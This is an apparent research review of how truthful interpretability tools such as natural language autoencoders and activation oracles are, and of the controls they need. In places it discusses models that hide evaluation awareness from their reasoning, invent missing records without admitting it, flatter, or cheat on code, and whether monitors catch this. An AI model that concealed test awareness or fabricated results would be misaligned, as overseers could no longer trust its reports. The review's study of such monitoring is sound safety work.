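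### Finding an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score tests whether a description is sufficient to recover an activation, not whether it is true. They divide descriptions into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterize what it does. In their example, the first clause says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second clause would not lower the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, its effect on the score depends only on whether it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original.

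They contrast this with an intervention from earlier work, in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the computation, the swap would probably have left the answer unchanged, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation.

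A reconstruction score can't show whether a description is true. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only Texas from them, even though only the first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

The rhyming experiment looks like a counterexample, because changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed what Opus 4.6 wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the reconstruction, but the words affect the score only through that movement. Only a separate test, steering the model, showed what the vector did. They suggest making that test routine. An auditor would edit a claim about what a state does and mark the claim as unverified if the reconstruction stayed the same. If the reconstruction changed, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the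 two reconstructions and check whether its behavior changed as the claim predicts. This would test the claim, but not whether the verbalizer had read it in the activation.

### What identification does guarantee

The best reply to this argument is that a description can identify its activation only if it depends on that activation. Chalnev's verbalizer produced descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which a verbalizer writing from its prior alone could not do.

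The reply is stronger if the reader takes the descriptions literally. Suppose each description makes nine independent claims, and each claim is true of half of all activations. If one claim is false, the other eight match the description's own activation. A randomly chosen activation matches at least eight with probability 10/512, or about 2%, so the description fits its own activation better about 98% of the time. With three false claims, this falls to about 75%. A description with mostly false claims would usually fit the other activation better. If a literal reader identified the right activation almost every time, that would therefore be good evidence that most of the claims are true, but weak evidence about any one of them.

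A reconstructor can recover an activation from a false description if it has learned what the verbalizer's regular mistakes indicate. Chalnev, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, calls his decoder's outputs "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation". Simple linear probes also classified the same activations better than his decoder.

### Training an autoencoder on false descriptions

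*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses an experiment that tested how true a description must be to get a good reconstruction score. The researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, but changed the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start, the first stage of training.

They began with content irrelevant to the text. In one run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words that don't vary with the activation waste that space. The reconstruction score therefore removes one kind of falsehood,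 content unrelated to the activation.

The researchers then told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Once the verbalizers were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged their claims about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can check whether it is true of the model's computation.

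| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's summaries after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made roughly ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning improved the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions but made its claims less plausible. An autoencoder can therefore score 0.68 even when its descriptions are almost entirely false, and an auditor could not have told from the two scores alone which autoencoder had been trained on false summaries.

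One of the test texts described strength training and ended at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The ordinary verbalizer described it as marketing for exercise and rehabilitation equipment, and the other verbalizer described it as a book on exercise design. Both invented most of the details but got the general subject and the final fragment "exer" right.

This example fits both explanations the researchers propose. The first is that a few correct details are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. A typical description has three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token, where the activation comes from. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that this paragraph matters most. When the researchers removed it, the reconstruction became much worse, but removing both of the others made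 little difference. They also trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached 0.67 after 540 steps.

This explanation also suggests that the plausibility figures understate how much correct information the descriptions contain. If a description quotes "exer" correctly but makes a false claim about what must follow, the judge will mark the claim as false, even though the reconstructor can still use the quoted fragment.

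The second explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the text, and the reconstructor learns the pattern. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. They have less evidence for this explanation. A direct test would be to remove the last paragraph from the false descriptions and measure what the reconstructor could still recover from the rest.

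A quick follow-up experiment shows how many styles of description can score well. The researchers trained an autoencoder to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After the warm start, the verbalizer quoted badly and the reconstruction explained only 0.19 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, but the verbalizer still didn't quote accurately. For a text about paleo diet recipes, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook that ended on the right token.

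### Flipping one claim at a time

These experiments compare whole descriptions. To find out which claims the reconstruction depends on, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed them one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. He measured reconstruction by

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and cos is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts, so a score of zero means that the reconstruction does no better than under a shuffled-signal control. The grounding of a claim is the drop in this score when an edit makes that claim false and leaves everything else alone:

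grounding = r(description) − r(description with the claim changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. A grounded claim can still be false, and a true claim can be ungrounded if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 4.2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. These results depend on careful editing. Dingeto compared two language models as editors. One changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the apparent grounding about seven times larger. He used the other, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

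Even so, 2.1% is a lower bound. In a separate control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the flipping test also detected only 28% of grounded claims, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because the control used a different procedure and a topic may be easier to detect than a name or a date.

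Flipping claims one at a time also misses information that several claims share. If a description mentions Paris, the Eiffel Tower and the French capital, the reconstructor can probably still recover Paris after an edit to any one of them. When Dingeto masked all the content words together, the descriptions lost 96% of their score. The single-claim test therefore shows that few claims are needed individually, but the reconstructor may still use the other 98%.

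Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends on the general meaning of the text. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89% of the score, so exact wording matters little. Masking the content words doesn't separate general meaning from specific facts, since both depend on those words. Linear probes provide better support for the conclusion. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for general meaning. The verbalizer may have filled in many details that were missing from the activation or hard to read there.

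For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the correct word was among the 50 that Qwen's output layer ranked highest. It was for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the verbalizer read and for 10.1% at a much later layer. Reading a later layer might therefore help with some errors, but most of the correct words were not in the top 50 there either.

### Private codes

Dingeto also built a setting where the truth of every claim was known. He trained small language models on stories made from a template with five details: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer received an activation taken after the first three details but before the last two, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending. The table shows a description that scored 0.94 and how much that score fell when he changed each detail.

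| Detail | In the story | In the description | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the correct name, but it relied on three false details. One of these, "paint", was about an event the model had not yet reached, so the reconstructor must have used the word for something other than its ordinary meaning. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found codes in all five runs of standard training, across two kinds of story. These codes are real examples of what the imaginary verbalizer does when it writes "a text about sailing" for every recipe.

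To confirm that the codes were conventions between the two trained models, he replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that was not trained on the verbalizer's output. For details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just the result of a weaker reconstructor. The result was nearly the same with a reconstructor trained on different sentence templates.

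Unlike the translation and paraphrase tests, this control can detect codes carried by the claims themselves, because an independent reader will take "market" to mean a market.

However, the synthetic setting may encourage codes, because the template requires the verbalizer to name an activity and an ending that it cannot infer. Those two words are then free for other uses. A verbalizer that writes open-ended English doesn't have to fill in such words, though it has many other choices of wording. Dingeto reports the swap only for the synthetic models. In the released autoencoder, he attributes most of the ungrounded details to information missing from the activation.

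### Training the target model instead

A better verbalizer cannot read a detail from an activation that lacks it. Dingeto tried rewarding the released verbalizer for grounded claims, but it showed no improvement on the independent test. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

His proposed fix, RECAP, changes the target model. During training, simple linear predictors read its activations at one layer and try to recover facts that the developer has chosen in advance. The model learns to minimize

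total loss = language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the second term matters. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts easy to read while it learns to predict text. The facts come from the text itself, so a verbalizer and reconstructor cannot satisfy the second term with a private code.

In the synthetic stories, newly trained verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. For the story about Mia, the verbalizer now gave the right name, place and object, and changing any of them lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33. It still guessed an ending, but the reconstruction no longer depended on that guess. The target model's language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

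The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. Of the words that verbalizers for the RECAP version reported as nearby, 44% did occur nearby, compared with 6% for an unmodified control. A newly trained linear probe recovered the chosen words more accurately than the verbalizers did, so the verbalizers still left out or misreported available information.

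RECAP cannot repair descriptions of a model whose weights are fixed, and it helps only with facts chosen beforehand. When training continued without the added predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. RECAP shows only that a fact is stored in a readable form. In one test, changing the activation that held the chosen facts barely affected the model's behavior, so even a true and grounded description may not explain what the model does.

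### One false claim against the original description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï) compares two tasks. Identification tests whether a description fits its own activation better than descriptions of other activations do. Discrimination tests whether a true description fits better than a false description of the same activation. Training rewards only reconstruction of one activation at a time and never compares a description with a false alternative.

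He used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation won. The verbalizer's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won 60.2% of the time against copies of itself with one claim changed, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations.

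The distance from chance, in standard errors, is

(60.2 − 50) / 6.7 ≈ 1.5

If the reconstructor had no preference, a result at least this far from 50% in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the data are compatible with either no discrimination or a moderate amount. The same average and spread across about 58 conversations would have reached the usual threshold for significance. Mechanically replacing single words, which doesn't necessarily make any claim false, gave results between 48% and 51%. This is a hint that the reconstructor responds weakly to meaning.

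In one conversation, the edited description changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to a paraphrase than to a false claim.

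An important weakness of the comparison is that Denamganaï assumes the original description is true. If the verbalizer had already made a mistake, the edit may have replaced one false claim with another, and there would be no reason for the original to win. In Dingeto's sample of descriptions, about three quarters of the claims were false. If the same was true here, and the original won half the time when both claims were false, an overall win rate of 60.2% would imply that the original won about 91% of the time when it was true. This is only an illustration, because the two samples come from different kinds of text. Checking each original claim against the conversation before editing it would make the result much easier to interpret.

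The test also measures the reconstruction score rather than what a person would learn from the description. If the verbalizer correctly writes "trademark", a reader learns the right fact. But the score would barely have changed if it had written "copyright", so a high score gives the reader little reason to trust that word.

Reading the reconstructor's output with a trained probe might help. The probe distinguished original descriptions from versions with superficial changes 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the simple comparison of directions, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on false claims. He also suggests training autoencoders to prefer true descriptions over closely matched false ones.

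Descriptions with one changed claim were matched to their own activation from among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals and 2.5% by chance. This is the clearest result, and it holds whether or not the original descriptions were true. A description can therefore pass a shuffled-signal control, even with near-perfect accuracy, while containing false details. The control compares it with descriptions of unrelated texts, which differ in many ways, so the remaining correct information is enough to distinguish it. A control for details has to keep the subject the same and change only the claim being tested.

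All of this evidence comes from small models, and Dingeto and Denamganaï each audited a single released checkpoint. Larger verbalizers may make fewer false claims. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details were true. Those figures are well above the 7.6% for the ordinary Qwen autoencoder, even though the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61 against 0.70). The models, texts and judges differed, so the gap in accuracy is uncertain, but the comparison does not support ranking autoencoders for truthfulness by their reconstruction scores.

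## Whether descriptions add anything to the transcript, August to November 2026

A description helps an auditor who already has the transcript (the prompt and the model's response) only if it adds something to it. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues found that three activation-reading tools did not help a strong reader predict how a model would behave. In November, Bazzani and Mossing found that a weaker reader did better with descriptions than with the text itself.

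### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues needed causal questions whose answers they could measure. Their pipeline, CHIVE, mostly uses prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Opus then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the behavior's frequency changes.

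In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the names had caused most of the mistakes.

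Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. The gap protects against sampling noise, because the difference between two batches of 30 responses can have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims come from edits that Opus had considered promising enough to try, so a reader can't easily dismiss them. The researchers also removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

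### The same reader with and without tools

Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline, it had only the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, which answered questions about part of the transcript. The second was a natural language autoencoder, which described up to 32 tokens per call. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few learned features, each with a short label. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

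The table shows the AUC for the claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

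No tool helped any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools did not help Opus with Qwen3-8B either. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no significant difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

An AUC of 0.81 seems to leave room for improvement, although nobody knows how well these effects can be predicted without running the edit. Another experiment in the paper suggests that better predictions than Opus's are possible. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behavior. On the unfiltered set of claims, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus did from the same transcripts.

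### What the descriptions left out

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but not that one caused the other. Among 479 claims whose edit changed Gemma's behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for three, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions of every token, rather than only the tokens Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

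Weaker clues were more common. A language model that was not told which claims were true found supporting clues for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These clues alone predicted the answers with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Combining the two improved the AUC by 0.001 over the transcript-only predictor, so the clues added almost no information beyond the transcript.

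Individual descriptions did change Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. From the transcript, Opus gave a probability of 0.50 that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions never mentioned that MiniLM can't generate text, so Opus lowered its estimate to 0.25. When the requirement was added, the recommendation did not change.

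In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, which was the right subject but suggested the wrong cause. Opus concluded that changing the default would probably not matter, and lowered its probability that it would from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing it did matter.

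Overall, the natural language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. With a test set of mostly false claims, the autoencoder would have looked useful.

### A weaker reader of the same text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model might notice but not report. They collected blog posts by people in three age groups, book excerpts from three eras between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. They removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then had to identify the age group, era or native language, either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions.

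Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source.

How much a description adds therefore depends on the reader. Suppose Qwen can identify the era of 50% of excerpts from the text and 65% from the descriptions, while a stronger reader can identify 90% from the text. The descriptions would add at least 15 points to Qwen's accuracy, provided that it could ignore the text if given both, but they might add nothing to the stronger reader's. The concept of usable information captures this dependence on the reader, but its definition assumes that a reader can always ignore unhelpful evidence, which Gemini evidently could not do.

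Bazzani and Mossing interpret the result as latent knowledge, which Qwen has but cannot or will not state. That is plausible, because knowing when a book was written helps predict its next word, and chat training gives a model little reason to guess at an author's background. But the verbalizer had other advantages. It was first trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and may have learned from them to draw such inferences from text it recovered from the activations. Qwen also received eight descriptions for each position, or 32 to 64 per text. As with activation oracles, a fairer baseline would be a model with similar training that reads the text instead of the activations.

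The baseline for testing whether a tool would improve an audit should be the best reader available to the auditor. But if that reader is stronger than the target model, its success does not show what information the target model has, since Opus might recognize a Japanese speaker's English whether or not Qwen does. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors were all much more capable than their target models. Auditors of the most capable models will not have that advantage, so the null result may not apply to them.

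In a separate experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the effect of explanations also depended on the reader. They trained target models to explain their own behavior, without a verbalizer, and gave the explanations to five predictors. The explanations helped the weakest predictors. The strongest already did well from the transcript, and explanations that were confident but wrong made them less accurate.

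### Hints, fabrications and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing next tested whether descriptions could reveal the cause of a mistake. They gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If Qwen chose the marked answer to the last question, the square might have misled it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. To tell these cases apart, they removed the square from the last question and asked again. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched on difficulty, and asked a language model to distinguish them using the description of the activation at the last square. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar test, but asked only whether the squares marked right answers, which anyone can check in the text.

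Another test used 62 impossible clerical tasks, for example ones where a tool was broken. The researchers kept cases where Qwen invented the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions called the invented records "mock" or "fake", and the false alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the autoencoder. A reader of the transcript could presumably also notice that the tool had failed, so detecting the fabrication doesn't show that the activations added anything.

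Bazzani and Mossing also tracked performance during training. All the scores they plotted improved in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, but then they diverged:

- Detection of secret words and of concepts injected into the activations continued to improve for most of training.
- Scores on hints and authors' ages stayed flat, and giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and positions did not help.
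- Scores on historical eras and on methods for solving mathematics problems declined, even as the reconstructions got better.

The flat scores may mean that the activations contain little more information on these subjects. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues' null result as support for this explanation on hints. They also point out that even Opus found age much harder to infer from the text than era or native language. The declining scores suggest instead that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstruction. Where scores kept rising, the decoder might simply need more training.

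Their reward for factual claims is similarly limited, because the judge checked each description against the text and four sampled continuations, and neither added nor deducted points for claims about the model's inner state. The reward can therefore make descriptions more accurate about the text, but it gives no direct incentive to be right about anything the text can't confirm or rule out. When the reward applied throughout training, descriptions could also become vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary autoencoder invented connections to Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

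### An influence that the response does not mention

Activations can carry the influence of a prompt even when the response doesn't mention it. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small models whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user said they thought the writer was. Adding this opinion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. In samples of 500 responses to prompts with the opinion, only four of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's explicitly mentioned it.

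To isolate the effect, they kept a response fixed, placed it after each version of the prompt, and compared the probabilities the model gave to every next token. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model, given one prompt, would produce the probabilities it gave with the other. Their measure of success was

recovery = 1 − (difference remaining after the edit) / (difference without the edit)

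where the difference is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Recovery for DeepSeek was 47.8%. When they instead trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations, recovery was only 20.4%, and for Gemma it was negative. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first network could edit the whole prompt and the second only the final question and the response. Still, it is a warning for natural language autoencoders: a closer match to an activation may not preserve what matters for behavior.

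Finally, they used counterfactual patching on the original models. Replacing the activations at the final question and at filler tokens such as line breaks recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. The patches they tested recovered roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patches to the same number of random tokens.

Part of the unspoken influence therefore passes through tokens whose wording gives no sign of it. Im and colleagues present this as a way for activation-based methods to complement the written reasoning, despite Karvonen and colleagues' result. But they needed to run the model with both prompts, which Karvonen and colleagues did not allow their predictors to do. No one has tested whether a verbalizer could detect the influence from one run and describe it.

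### A model with a known, unspoken suspicion

Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody knows when a model has recognized a test without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models do this. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but leave tests and the sign out of its reasoning.

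When the system prompt identified the model as one of the company's, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison. The sign therefore responds to the idea of evaluation, but without such a statement it mostly follows exam-like formatting. It correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) but not with its remarks about someone's intent to test it (−0.09), which matter more for safety.

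The researchers then tested whether tools built on the original model could predict the sign from earlier activations. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely later on, reached 0.717. The best activation oracle setup reached 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the same model without oracle training. Even these modest figures overstate performance, because the best of many versions were picked using the same benchmarks.

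On one benchmark, BBH, the prompt's first word alone ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, while the oracle scored only 0.716. Donnelly and colleagues did not test a natural language autoencoder, so their results don't directly bear on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measurements of evaluation awareness.

### Implanted secrets and natural causes

The null results seem to conflict with verbalizers' success at finding secret words and their usefulness in the original auditing game. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the answer is in the prompt. An implanted secret appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. In their test, the cause was usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, which the predictor could already see, and the predictor had to determine whether it mattered.

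*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* formalizes part of this argument. A monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can outperform a transcript-only monitor only on claims that the transcript does not settle. These include claims about a secret in the weights and about the effect of a prompt edit, which also depends on the weights. Karvonen and colleagues' tools therefore could have added information, but did not. However, the definition ignores the reader's ability. Opus may be able to tell from a text when it was written while Qwen cannot, which is why Qwen could benefit from descriptions of the text.

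Supporters of verbalizers also value them as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, including the one on replies in unexpected languages. They gave two Claude models trained before that paper appeared a description of only the behavior and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. They wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have helped the models, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. But the result makes it less likely that those discoveries required access to activations.

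In a blog post on the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its models, often use these tools to describe what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behavior. Such claims can still imply a cause. For example, saying that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. Most of these case studies include no comparison using the transcript alone, so the researchers generally cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

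In the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post, one of the researchers calls the experiment a fair test but not the strongest case for interpretability. The strongest case would involve questions that are hard to answer by editing prompts, such as whether a model avoided serious harm because it suspected it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues' experiment comes closer to that case, and the tools they tried did poorly even when the cues were conspicuous.

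*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate "observer" role. Across five tasks, including detecting flattery and cheating on code, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence of privileged access.

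Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behavior. The larger models in the observer study also scored below the outside reader, which had no special training, so their low scores may reflect poor learning rather than a lack of access. The observer's lead over the outside reader is smaller, at 0.08, and some of it may come from the observer's training. If sharing weights helps, the observer gets that benefit without a verbalizer.

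## Which controls to require of an activation verbalizer

Each test so far rules out one way a verbalizer can be right without reading the target model's state, but none rules out all of them. A verbalizer that passes a shuffled-signal control may still be reconstructing the input text from the activations, and one that beats a reader of the transcript may be using its own knowledge. A convincing evaluation therefore needs several controls, run on the same items.

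In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the danger of missing controls by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results for language models. In one example, a simple probe partly predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The paper proposes that researchers state what they are trying to explain, report their uncertainty, test each finding against explicit alternatives, and say which alternatives remain.

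### A minimum set

The table applies that proposal to verbalizers.

| Control | Rival explanation | How to run it | Statistic | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | The question and the prior are enough | Keep the prompt and question, and remove the activation | Paired difference in accuracy or AUC | The answer may come from recovered text |
| Noise | The verbalizer learned common answers in training | Train and test a second copy on random vectors | Difference in score over several training runs | The answer may come from recovered text |
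| Shuffled signal | Any real activation would do | Use the activation from another item on the same subject | Paired difference in accuracy | The answer may come from recovered text, and other details may be false |
| Input-only with a strong reader | The transcript is enough | Give the reader the transcript, with and without the description | Gain from adding the description | The verbalizer may have done the reasoning itself |
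| Same text, different state | The verbalizer recovers the text | Keep the whole text, and change the weights or steer the model | How often the description names the right state, minus how often it names that state when it is absent | Natural states may be fainter than implanted ones |
| Counterfactual patching | The description would mention this fact anyway | Swap activations between inputs that differ in one fact | Share of answers that follow the donor, compared with placebo swaps | The answer may come from recovered text, and the target may not use the fact |
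| Target knows what the verbalizer doesn't | The verbalizer answers from its own weights | Teach the target new facts and keep them from the verbalizer | Accuracy, compared with always giving the most common answer | Facts learned in other ways may be harder to read |
| Single-claim rivals | The subject is right but the details are guesses | Compare a true claim with a false version of it | Share of pairs in which the true version wins | Claims that nobody can check remain untested |

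Removing the activation is easy, but the verbalizer may not have been trained on empty placeholders. A copy trained on noise, like the one in Jo and colleagues' EEG study, avoids this problem but requires another training run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests applying a random rotation to the activations instead, which takes less compute. Rotation preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but scrambles what each direction means. If the real activations score higher than each of 20 random rotations, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

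The wording of the question must stay the same in every condition, because it can change the result more than the activations do. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an activation oracle to test whether a model had settled on an answer before it wrote its reasoning. The test used activations from 16 responses in which the model recommended walking rather than driving. The oracle was right twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" about the same activations. The paper concludes that a negative result means little without a positive control for that wording, a case where the answer is known to be readable. A positive result also needs a no-signal baseline for the same wording. Guessing between two options would get about eight of the 16 right on average, and 11 or more right about 10% of the time.

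Positive controls also help explain failures on the same-text control. The activation oracle that gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases with identical tokens may have failed to decode the relevant information, or the activations may not have contained it. A linear probe on the same activations can help distinguish these cases. Bersia and Gaintseva found that a secret word could remain readable inside an oracle that failed to name it, so failing a control does not prove that the information is absent.

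Researchers can keep the text constant in several ways. Bersia and Gaintseva prompted their secret-keeping models to write controlled, uninformative text, and an oracle trained on the original model could still recover the secret words well from models trained to give hints. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes steering a model toward different personas while keeping the transcript unchanged. Someone who reads only the transcript has to guess the persona, so any verbalizer that beats chance must be using the activations. The paper also recommends confirming the new state independently, for example by checking how the steered model continues the text.

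To test whether a verbalizer can read out facts that only the target was trained on, the researcher should train the verbalizer on the possible answers but not on which answer belongs to whom. Otherwise it can fail merely because a word such as "Zephyrball" was missing from its training data. The researcher can also reverse the roles as a check. If only the verbalizer was trained on the facts, any score above guessing comes from the verbalizer, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with invented people.

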